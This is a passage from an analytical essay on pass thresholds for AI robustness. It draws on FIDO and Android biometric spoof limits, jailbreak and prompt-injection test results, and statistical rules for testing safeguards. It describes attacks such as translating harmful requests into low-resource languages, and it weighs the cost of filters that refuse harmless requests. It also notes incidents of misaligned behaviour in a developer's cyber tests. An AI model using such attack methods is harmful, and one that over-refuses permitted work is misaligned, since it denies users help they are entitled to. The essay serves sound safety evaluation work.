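The FIDO Alliance grades fakes by difficulty, using a simplified form of the attack-potential ratings from conventional security. A Level A fake, such as a printout of a photograph from social media, takes a layman less than a day to make. A Level B fake takes up to a week, some skill and better source material. Examples include gelatin fingers cast from a mould, paper masks and videos of the victim. Level C fakes, such as lifelike silicone masks, require experts with specialised equipment, and the certification test does not include them.

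The laboratory chooses six Level A kinds and eight Level B kinds. It makes one fake of each kind for each of 15 people, 210 in all, and presents every fake ten times. Each kind therefore gets 150 presentations, and the whole test has 2,100. (A presentation here can include several quick attempts, if the product allows them before it gives a decision.)

For phones and other login devices, the limit is 15% at the lower levels and 7% at the higher ones, applied separately to each kind of attack. At 7%, a device may accept up to 10 of the 150 presentations of each kind. If it accepts 11 of any one kind, it fails, however well it did against the other 13.

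FIDO has a separate programme for remote identity checks, in which software compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. These systems must meet the 7% limit for every kind of fake and also accept no more than 4% of fakes across all kinds, or 84 of 2,100. A system that accepted 10 fakes of each kind would meet the first limit but fail the second, because it would accept 140 in total.

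A limit on the worst kind is stricter than it looks because a product has 14 chances to fail. If presentations were independent, a device with a true acceptance rate of 5% for every kind would stay within 10 successes on a given kind about 87% of the time, but on all 14 kinds only about 14% of the time. A device with a true rate of 3% would pass on all 14 about 92% of the time. The FIDO Alliance expects manufacturers to aim well below the limit to avoid failing by chance.

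Two details make the test easier to pass. Each make and model of printer counts as a separate kind of fake, so the 14 kinds may be less varied than they sound, although the laboratory must tailor four of the Level B kinds to the product's technology. The laboratory also has to give the manufacturer its recipes and materials "well in advance of testing". The manufacturer could tune its detector to those recipes, but it would not get a real attacker's recipes in advance.

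### Android limits the average and ties it to privileges

Android sorts fingerprint, face and iris recognition into three classes. For each class, the Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* gives the limits on the "spoof acceptance rate" and what the class may do.

| | Class 3 (strongest) | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all kinds of fake | Up to 7% | 7–20% | 20–30% |
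| Level A fakes | Up to 7% | Up to 20% | Up to 30% |
| Level B fakes | Up to 20% | Up to 30% | Up to 40% |
| Any single kind | Up to 40% (7% recommended) | Up to 40% (20% recommended) | Up to 40% (30% recommended) |
| Longest time before the phone asks for the PIN or password | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Other triggers for the PIN or password | None listed | 4 hours idle, or 3 failed attempts | 4 hours idle, or 3 failed attempts |
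| Use by apps | Yes, including release of protected keys | Yes, but cannot release protected keys | None |

Protected keys are cryptographic secrets that an app can use, for instance to approve a payment, only after the owner confirms their identity. A Class 2 face scanner can let the owner into an app but can't release such a key. A Class 1 scanner can only unlock the screen.

Having several thresholds instead of one lets manufacturers keep selling weak sensors while limiting how they are used. A manufacturer whose face recognition accepts 15% of fakes can still sell it, but the device's owner must enter a PIN more often and can't use the scanner to release the keys that protect payments. The responsible body can set each threshold according to what an intruder would gain.

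The tiers don't fully separate low-stakes uses from high-stakes ones. All three classes are allowed to unlock the screen, and on many phones an unlocked screen gives access to email, which an intruder can use to reset other passwords. The effective limit for that harm is the 30% average for Class 1.

Android's test is smaller than FIDO's. At least ten people enrol, and the tester makes at least ten attempts against each enrolment. For face recognition, the tester first tries each kind of fake at many angles, in steps of 10 degrees, to find the position that unlocks the phone most reliably, then uses that position for all the attempts that count. The test is therefore designed to measure the worst case within each kind of fake, but the main limit applies to the average across kinds.

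The two schemes also count failed readings differently. Suppose a tester presents a fake 100 times. The phone can't get a reading 50 times, rejects the fake 45 times and unlocks 5 times. FIDO counts a failed reading as a successful defence, so the acceptance rate is 5%. Android excludes failed readings, so the rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%. The same sensor would therefore meet FIDO's 7% limit and exceed Android's.

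### The average and the worst kind

A phone could meet every compulsory Class 3 limit and still be easy to break into. Suppose a tester uses FIDO's mix of six Level A and eight Level B kinds of attack, with equal numbers of attempts. One Level A kind, a printed photograph, unlocks the phone 40% of the time, and the other 13 kinds never work. The average is 6.7% for Level A and 2.9% for all kinds, so the phone qualifies as Class 3, but FIDO would reject it at every level.

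A thief who knew about the photograph would use only that. If tries were independent, three of them would unlock the phone 78% of the time. The average of 2.9% applies to a thief who picks a fake at random, which is unrealistic once someone posts the working method online. A tester can also improve the average by adding fakes that never work, just as adding easy cases improves the content filter's overall pass rate.

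FIDO's remote programme has the better design because it sets a limit for each kind of fake, which stops a single weak spot, as well as an overall limit, which stops a system from being mediocre everywhere. Using the average has some merit, since many thieves won't know which fake suits which phone and may have only one good photograph of the owner. A limit on the worst kind is also sensitive to bad luck and to how finely the tester divides the kinds. But these are reasons to test the worst kind again with more presentations, or to define the kinds more carefully, and they don't justify certifying a phone with a known weakness as "strong".

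### Where the numbers came from

*Better Biometrics in Android P* (Mohan, 2018) explains that Google chose this threshold because most fingerprint sensors already had a spoof acceptance rate of about 7%, which made it an appropriate starting standard for faces and irises too. This is a clear example of a performance-based threshold, as the post does not estimate how many thieves make fake fingers or what they steal.

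Mohan added that the threshold could come down as sensors improved. The main limit for the top class is still 7%, and Android Open Source Project's *Android 16 Compatibility Definition* (2025) lists no changes to the biometric limits. But the rules for sensors above 7% have changed. In 2018 there were two classes, and any sensor above 7% was classed as weak, which meant apps could not use it. Now apps can make limited use of a sensor between 7% and 20%, but still cannot use one above 20%.

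Products appear to have improved more than the threshold has tightened, and a 7% limit that once described typical fingerprint sensors may now be much looser than the best products need. trinamiX's *Certified to meet the highest biometric security demands* reports that the company's face recognition accepted no fakes in its Android and FIDO tests. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that Google should only call a sensor strong if it accepts closer to 1% of fakes, and that Google avoided the question of why the top class allowed so many.

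FIDO's limits have changed more, and not always in the same direction. The first row below comes from the 2018 edition of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, the second from the 2020 edition, and the third from the revision history in the 2025 edition.

| Year | Kinds of fake | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 Level A, 4 Level B | Under 20% for five of the six and three of the four; under 50% for all |
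| 2020 | 6 Level A, 6 Level B | Under 7% for every kind |
| 2021 | 6 Level A, 8 Level B | 15% for every kind at the lower level, 7% at the higher |

The original rule excused one bad result at each level of difficulty. A certified device could accept one kind of gelatin finger 49% of the time, so an attacker who knew how to make that kind would get in about half the time. In 2020 the FIDO Alliance removed the exception and cut the limit to about a third of what it had been. A year later it added the 15% level, which allowed a device with a worst result of 10% to be certified again. It also reduced the number of people in the test from 25 to 15.

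The sections that set these limits don't explain why the FIDO Alliance chose 20%, 15%, 7% or 4%. Google had published the same 7% figure two years earlier, so FIDO may have adopted it for consistency, but that is a guess. In Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches biometric certification program to grow industry trust*, Brett McDowell, FIDO's director at the time, explained the programme's purpose by citing online services' need to assess the risk of fraud from lost or stolen devices. A service can use an acceptance rate in such an assessment, but this purpose doesn't determine where the limit should be.

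At least one FIDO limit seems to come from the size of the test. At the higher level of the remote programme, a system may accept at most 1 in 3,000 strangers, which the document ties to a test with 100 people. A hundred people give 4,950 pairs to compare, and if the system wrongly matches none of them, this supports a limit of roughly 1 in 3,000 at the 80% confidence FIDO uses. If so, the threshold reflects what an affordable test can show, rather than what products can achieve or what losses are tolerable.

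Invented figures can illustrate an analysis of loss for phones. Suppose thieves steal a million phones a year, one thief in 1,000 makes a fake of the owner's finger, and each break-in costs $2,000. If a fake passes 7% of the time and each thief gets five independent tries, about 30% of those 1,000 thieves succeed and the yearly loss is about $600,000. At 1% per try, the loss is about $98,000. The stricter limit would save roughly $500,000 a year, or 50 cents for each stolen phone.

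Whether that is worth having depends partly on how many owners the stricter sensor would lock out. When the FIDO Alliance tightened its limit on fakes in 2020, it also relaxed the limit on rejecting genuine users from 3% to 5%. The revision history doesn't connect the two changes, but a detector that requires stronger evidence of a living finger will usually reject more real ones. On these invented numbers, 7% looks tolerable for phones, mainly because so few thieves make a fake, but Google's stated reason for the figure doesn't depend on how many do.

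### What carries over to other AI systems

Setting a separate limit for each kind of attack would also work well for chatbots, but their developers would find it harder to list the kinds. People can invent and share new wordings much faster than makers of fake fingers can invent new materials.

Android's practice of tying privileges to robustness can also be applied to AI assistants. If an assistant gets a mediocre result against prompt injection, a company could allow it to summarise web pages but not to send email or spend money. The company could then release the assistant with fewer permissions instead of keeping it off the market.

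These percentages don't transfer to chatbots. A 7% acceptance rate is tolerable on a phone because the attacker must have the phone, obtain a copy of the owner's fingerprint or face, and make a fake that works for only that person. The phone also stops accepting fingerprints after a few failures and requires a PIN. At the same rate, a chatbot user with 50 independent tries would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting tries also works better on a phone, because a chatbot user can open a second account but a thief can't get a second copy of the phone.

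Attacks on road signs fall in between. A sticker that fools a camera takes physical effort, like a fake finger, but it stays in place, so every passing car is exposed to it, and the cars have no PIN to fall back on.

The pass marks cover only attacks on the sensor, known as presentation attacks. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or generated video into the software. Such attacks are easy to repeat and are the closest biometric equivalent to attacking a chatbot through its text input. Neither FIDO nor Android sets a limit on their success rate. FIDO requires makers of remote face checks to document their protections, and the laboratory checks the documentation. Android requires Classes 2 and 3 to keep synthetic data out even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. European rules now go further for companies that provide legally recognised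 electronic signatures and similar services. Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that these companies have until the end of 2026 to complete tests that cover both injection and presentation attacks.

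## What to do when the best achievable robustness is not enough

Sometimes the risk-based threshold is stricter than anything current systems can meet. In the worked example, a chatbot faced 1,000 serious attackers a year, and a tolerable loss of $1 million allowed at most 1% of them to succeed. Suppose the best available safeguards let 8% succeed. The expected loss is then

1,000 × 0.08 × 0.01 × $10 million = $8 million a year

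The responsible body can respond in six ways. Five of them change a term in this product, and the sixth changes the limit.

| Response | Term it changes | What would bring $8 million down to $1 million | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the system | Number of attackers | Falls to zero for this system | Attackers use another model |
| Restrict access | Number of attackers | 125 instead of 1,000 | Stolen accounts, dishonest insiders |
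| Remove the dangerous function | Share of bypasses that cause harm | 0.125% instead of 1% | Attackers find the missing piece elsewhere |
| Cap attempts | Share of attackers who succeed | 6 attempts each instead of 50, if attempts are independent | New accounts |
| Add a layer of defence | Share of attackers who succeed | A layer that stops 7 of every 8 attackers who beat the existing ones | One trick that beats both |
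| Accept the risk | The limit | Nothing: the loss stays at $8 million | |

Restricting access helps less than the table suggests, because trusted users often get looser safeguards for their work. If the safeguards no longer stop anyone, the share of malicious users who succeed rises to 100%, and the limit allows only 10 of them instead of 125. Vetted users also tend to be skilled, so a dishonest one is more likely than an unvetted user to cause real harm with an answer.

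A developer can remove a function instead of filtering it, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by not connecting an assistant to a payment system. A jailbreak then can't unlock that function. A filter leaves the function in place, so it lowers the share of attackers who succeed but doesn't limit what they can do once they succeed.

Under a cap of 6 attempts per account, an attacker with eight accounts still has 48, which is nearly the original 50.

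The developer needs to know how well an added layer stops attacks that have already beaten the other layers. A new filter might stop 90% of attacks in general but only half of the ones that get past the other layers, which would reduce the loss only to $4 million. Layers that work in different ways are less likely to share a weakness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment training, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Monitoring can still catch an attacker after the filters have failed, if the harm takes long enough.

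A developer who needs to cut the loss eightfold can combine three measures that each halve it, if each still works on the attackers who get past the other two. Few developers will find a single measure that does this alone.

Accepting the risk can be reasonable, for example when the system prevents more harm than it adds. But the body should keep the $1 million limit and record an exception that states the size of the gap, the reason for it, who approved the exception and when it ends. If the body raises the limit to $8 million instead, the system passes and its result no longer shows the shortfall.

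### What Anthropic and OpenAI chose

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic considered the model so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. It called the release a "gated research preview" and committed $100 million in usage credits. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

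The restriction affected two terms of the calculation. It immediately cut the number of possible attackers, and it gave the partners time to find and fix flaws in their software, leaving fewer for anyone who later misused a similar model to exploit. Those fixes remain after the restriction ends, which makes a temporary restriction more useful than it looks. However, Anthropic justified the decision by the model's abilities, not by a measured attack success rate, so the case shows how a developer can respond to a shortfall in robustness but not how to measure one.

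Two months later Anthropic combined restricted access with blocked functions. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gave Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this division for version 5.1 in September. The approach resembles Android's practice of giving weaker sensors fewer privileges, except that Anthropic bases privileges on who the user is.

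In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests and answers. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Amodei, 2026, quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

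Johnson's article mixes this pause in release with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. Only the pause in release was a response to filters that fell short. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that it did not affect models already on sale.

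Amodei's wording fits a risk-based threshold, because the standard rises with the model's abilities. If a more capable model raises the share of bypasses that cause harm from 1% to 4%, the limit on successful attackers falls from 1% to 0.25%. Safeguards that let 0.8% of attackers succeed would pass on the old model but fail on the new one. But the passage gives no figure for the standard, so outsiders can't check whether the classifiers have reached it when the releases resume.

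OpenAI relied more on added defences. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability under the company's own rules. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which required stronger safeguards for release. Like the risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice, the level doesn't specify how often those safeguards may fail.

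### The cost of stricter filters

A chatbot that refuses every request would pass any limit on successful attacks, so "the best achievable robustness" has no meaning until someone also sets a limit on how many harmless requests the system may refuse.

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones will stop 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the developer tightens it to catch 99%, and the share of harmless requests blocked rises to 5%, the filter will stop 4 more harmful requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones, which is about 10,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

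Whether 10,000 needless refusals are too many depends on the harm the filter prevents. In the worked example, 1% of bypasses lead to a loss of $10 million, so one bypass costs $100,000 on average. If each needless refusal wastes 50 cents' worth of a user's time, 10,000 of them cost $5,000, and the stricter filter is worth having even if most blocked attackers try again and succeed. That many refusals would be unreasonable for a filter against rude poems, because a bypass would do little harm.

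When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to trigger, so harmless requests set them off in fewer than 5%. But an average over all users doesn't show how often the safeguards affect people who work close to the dangerous topics, such as security engineers, who may trigger them every day.

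Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company chose "a wider safety margin" because the model had become better at hacking, and that the filters would still block some benign uses. The filters produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but still triggered more readily than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic also narrowed what it blocks, so that every user can use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders constantly need to do.

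Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the difference between their scores shows how much the stricter safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on Anthropic's published results, reports a difference of 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes it to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The post also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the weaker fallback model. A tester who attacked only the main model would have missed all of them, so the threshold has to apply to the whole product.

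Outside testers have begun to measure both kinds of error together. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index that gives models harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects. The index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used. The score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on the refusals.

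A single score of this kind helps a buyer compare products, but it makes a poor pass threshold because a high result on one half can offset a low result on the other. If refusals counted double, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3. A model that refuses 90% and answers 88% would get the same score, although it complies with ten times as many harmful requests. The responsible body should set the two limits separately and require a system to meet both.

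The index also covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects that call for judgement. Filters probably do most of their unintended damage in those subjects, so the limit on refusals needs its own test requests, written by the people whose work the filter interrupts. A body might allow a chatbot to refuse 1% of ordinary harmless requests and 10% of legitimate security questions. If no system can meet both these limits and the limit on attacks, the body can relax the limits on refusals first, since a refusal usually just wastes some of a user's time and a successful attack may do much more harm. If systems still fall short once the refusal limits are as loose as users will tolerate, the body has to turn to the other responses.

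### A precedent in air pollution law

US law on toxic air pollution combines the two methods in sequence. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, as Congress wrote it in 1970, was based purely on risk. It required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". Scientists knew of no safe dose for many substances that cause cancer, so a strict reading seemed to require zero emissions, which would have closed whole industries. The EPA mostly avoided this by not acting, and set standards for only seven pollutants in twenty years.

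In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and told the EPA to start with what the best plants already achieved. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar one. Existing plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12% in their category, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30. The EPA may set stricter standards after considering the cost.

Within eight years of setting such a standard, the EPA must review the risk that remains. If the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, the agency must decide whether to tighten the standard. It normally treats risks above about 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, whatever they would cost to reduce, and weighs cost and feasibility for risks below that level. These two thresholds create three regions much like those of the British ALARP rule. In 2024, for example, the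 EPA judged the risk from plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide to be unacceptable and tightened the plants' emission limits.

Congress also provided for cases where the technology to meet a standard is not available. The President may then exempt a plant for up to two years if national security requires it. President Trump used this power for some sterilising plants in July 2025. Those exemptions were public and had an end date, though people can disagree about whether they were justified.

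Much of this would carry over to chatbots. FAR.AI's floor already resembles the first step. Gray Swan's November contest covered about two dozen models, so the rule for small categories would set the standard at the average of the best five. The review of remaining risk would then prevent weak industry performance from setting the limit permanently.

The EPA's eight-year wait would not work for AI models. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1 in five months, so a review on the EPA's schedule would cover models that nobody used any more. The wait also makes sense only for harm that builds up slowly. The EPA's cancer figures assume a lifetime of exposure, usually 70 years, and eight years above the limit is about a ninth of that. A jailbroken model could help someone make a weapon within a month of its release. The EPA has also often missed its deadlines, and environmental groups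 have sued to force it to do overdue reviews. A regulator would probably face the same pressure to leave a popular chatbot alone once millions of people relied on it.

When a regulator withdraws a chatbot, some of its attackers move to another one. A regulator that reviews one product at a time will therefore overstate how much harm each withdrawal prevents.

The order should therefore depend on the worst plausible harm. For fraud, insults or spam, a regulator could let systems onto the market once they matched the best current products, then review the remaining risk after six months using real incident figures. For weapons and attacks on infrastructure, the developer should have to pass both steps before release. This loses the main convenience of the American law, under which nobody has to estimate the risk before plants start operating. But it keeps the minimum standard even where the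 risk estimate is too vague to support a decision.

### When the limit follows the technology

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers are lowering the standard of acceptable risk so that their products can meet it. The paper deals mainly with military uses, but the argument applies more widely.

Khlaaf and West start from the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis, proposed that a nuclear plant should never expose a person to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, and that designers should aim for 1 in 100 million. Starr also held that in a democracy technical experts should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much to tolerate. Khlaaf and West say that no public body has made this decision for AI. They say companies and safety organisations have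 made it instead, and have justified looser limits by citing a race with China and speculative dangers.

They also object to a definition they quote from Google DeepMind's safety framework, in which a developer sets "a robustness target" on the basis of a safety case. In established practice, they argue, a risk analysis produces the target, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. The order matters because a developer that works out its target while arguing that its own product is safe can easily arrive at one the product already meets.

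For comparison they give the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective equipment such as emergency shutdown systems.

| Level | How often the equipment may fail when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 1 | 1–10% | 10 to 100 times |

The 1% limit in the worked example is the boundary between levels 1 and 2. The three models in Gray Swan's table, which gave help with chemical or biological weapons in 1.4% to 6.2% of single attempts, would all fall in level 1. That rating is generous because the models, unlike an emergency valve, face opponents who can try again.

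Khlaaf and West show convincingly that the developers' frameworks lack numbers and that the public had no part in setting them. They have less evidence that anyone has lowered a limit for AI, because there was seldom a number to lower. They do show that AI faces looser standards than nuclear plants or weapons systems.

Later events partly support them. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and released the model. That estimate covers what the model might do by itself, not jailbreaks, and Anthropic may have considered a "low" risk acceptable all along. But unless a developer publishes its limit beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether it raised the limit to accommodate a higher risk.

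The usual reply is that a standard protects nobody if no system meets it. OpenAI takes a mild form of this position. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should agree on safeguards now, even if they are imperfect, and strengthen the rules as abilities grow. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

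The history of the Clean Air Act supports the reply. For twenty years the law required more than industry could deliver, and the regulator responded by leaving most toxic pollutants unregulated. A strict limit in one country may also lead attackers to use models they can download from another.

The reply is wrong as a general rule, though, because a standard also protects people by keeping systems off the market. Anthropic's pause is an example. The company's classifiers did not meet its standard for more capable models, so it held those models back from the general public, which prevented jailbreaks from spreading among public users. The reply holds only where the authority won't enforce the limit, or where attackers can easily get an equally capable system elsewhere. Both are factual questions that a developer relying on the reply should have to answer for its own product.

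Even where the reply holds, it is a reason to permit an exception rather than change the limit, because how much harm people should have to bear does not depend on how good current filters are. A body that lets a system operate above the limit can attach conditions such as restricted access and an end date, as Congress did with its two-year exemptions.

It matters who grants such exceptions. Amodei proposes that the US government should be able to block releases that present an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. The group still prefers giving the government this power to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits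 of their own products. Publishing a numerical limit before anyone knows which model will fail it would settle how much harm is too much, though officials and developers could still dispute the estimates.

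## Testing whether a system meets the threshold

Testers can only estimate a system's true failure rate, because they run a limited number of attacks. The body that sets the threshold therefore also needs a decision rule that specifies which test results count as a pass. It should write this rule before testing starts, as Article 9 of the AI Act requires for thresholds, so that nobody can tailor the rule to the results.

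### What the decision rule must settle

The rule has to state the sample size, the confidence level, the number of successful attacks allowed, and what counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the definition of success can matter. It examines an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three small open models, the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when another model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. For one of the three models, 31 of 50 selected answers merely translated the request back into English.

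The rule also has to specify how many answers to collect per request. One of the models, Llama 2, refused all 50 harmful requests when the testers sent each one once, without a jailbreak. When they sent each request 100 times, unchanged, every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and the stricter grader counted half of the requests as broken.

A test can go wrong by passing a weak system or by failing a sound one. Quality engineers call the chance of passing a bad product the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Requiring 95% confidence limits the consumer's risk: a system whose true failure rate is at or above the limit will pass at most one test in 20. It does nothing to limit the producer's risk. (Nor does it mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being safe, which also depends on how many weak systems come in for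 testing.)

The body could instead put the burden of proof on the tester, and fail a system only if the results show that it exceeds the limit. Small tests would then favour the developer. Suppose the limit is 1% of attackers and one of 50 succeeds, which is 2%. A system exactly at the limit would let at least one of 50 attackers succeed about 39% of the time, so the result isn't strong evidence that the system exceeds the limit, and it passes. For help with weapons, the burden should be on the developer. For rude poems, keeping a sound product off the market may do more harm than allowing slightly more of them, so the body could accept a lower confidence level, such as the 80% that FIDO uses.

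### Tests that allow no successful attacks

In the simplest test, the system passes only if every attack fails. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system at the limit, this chance should be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the required number of attempts is about 3/p. This is the rule of three, which FAR.AI used for its lower bound on an attacker's costs.

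The worked example with a tolerable loss of $1 million a year led to a limit of about 0.02% per attempt. To show that a system meets the unrounded limit of 0.0201%, the tester needs 14,904 attempts with no successful attack. With the rounded limit, the rule of three gives 15,000 attempts.

Those attempts have to cover many requests, because testing only ten shows little about the others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* shows that drawing a new request at random for each attempt keeps the simple formula valid even if some requests are much easier to break than others, because only the average then matters.

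Checking the original limit of 1% of attackers directly takes almost the same effort and avoids assuming that one person's attempts are independent. The tester recruits 299 attackers, gives each 50 attempts (14,950 in all), and passes the system if none succeeds.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a real test of about this size. An automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds tried to make chatbots reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.02%, but only roughly, because attacks that build on one another aren't independent trials. The filter's design is arguably better evidence than the count, because an attacker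 who gets the model to reveal a secret still has to disguise it to get past the filter.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a popular way of estimating uncertainty, repeatedly resampling the test results, gives a range of 0% to 0% when no attack has succeeded, because every resample contains only zeros. The exact upper bound in that case was 3.6%, which corresponds to 100 trials with no successful attack. This figure comes from a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% error between the two ends. The one-sided upper bound on the same results is 3.0%. A pass threshold needs only an upper bound, so the one-sided version fits better, but the rule should specify that bound. The two-sided version would require 368 attackers instead of 299.

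### Tests that allow some successful attacks

A test that allows no successes is cheap, but it rejects many sound systems. To allow some, the tester needs an exact binomial bound. If k of n attackers succeed, the upper bound on the true rate is the value of p at which a result of k or fewer successes has only a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attackers out of n. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the limit. The table gives four tests for the 1% limit. In each one, a system exactly at the limit has a chance of just under 5% of passing.

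| Successful attackers allowed | Attackers needed | Attempts, at 50 each | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 14,950 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 23,650 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 38,650 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 84,650 | 77% | Over 99.9% |

A system twice as good as the limit requires fails the smallest test 78% of the time, so a developer confident in its safeguards has good reason to pay for a larger one. If software plays the attackers and each attempt costs 10 cents to run and grade, the largest test costs about $8,500, which is little compared with the cost of a delayed launch. With human attackers at $100 each, it costs about $170,000.

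The tester has to choose a row beforehand and keep to it. Each row limits the consumer's risk to 5%, but the risk rises to about 7.6% if the tester recruits another 174 attackers and switches to the second row whenever one of the first 299 succeeds.

### Failure rates too low to test

Testing about 15,000 attempts is feasible, but aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is far too strict to verify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure. To keep the risks of accepting bad software and rejecting good software both low, they would need to see three failures, which would take 342 years.

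Engineers can try to shorten testing by recording how quickly a program improves as they fix its faults and then extrapolating. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as researchers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to become reliable enough, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to combine several programs written by different teams and multiply their failure rates, which is valid only if they fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. For the same reason, a developer can't just multiply the miss rates of three chatbot filters. To show that only one attack in a million gets past all three, the developer has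 to test them together, with about three million attempts.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by calculating how likely a run of failed attempts is to continue. If every success rate seems equally likely before the test, then after n attempts without a success, the chance that the next n will also fail is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. The users in the $1 million example make 50,000 malicious attempts a year. After 15,000 failed attempts in testing, the chance of a year without a break is about 23%. At least one break is therefore likely, which is compatible with the limit of about ten successful attackers a year.

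*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though it won't be practical in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Butler and Finelli also accept that quantification is possible in some cases. They calculate that testers could verify the one-in-a-billion figure in 16 days if the software received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second.

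Chatbots are closer to that favourable case than aircraft are, because a developer can run thousands of copies cheaply. Three billion attempts at a tenth of a cent each would cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford. But the tester would have to invent three billion attacks, and real attackers might use none of them.

### Attackers search instead of sampling

A statistical bound applies only to the set of attacks the tester samples from, but real attackers look for attacks the defence fails to stop.

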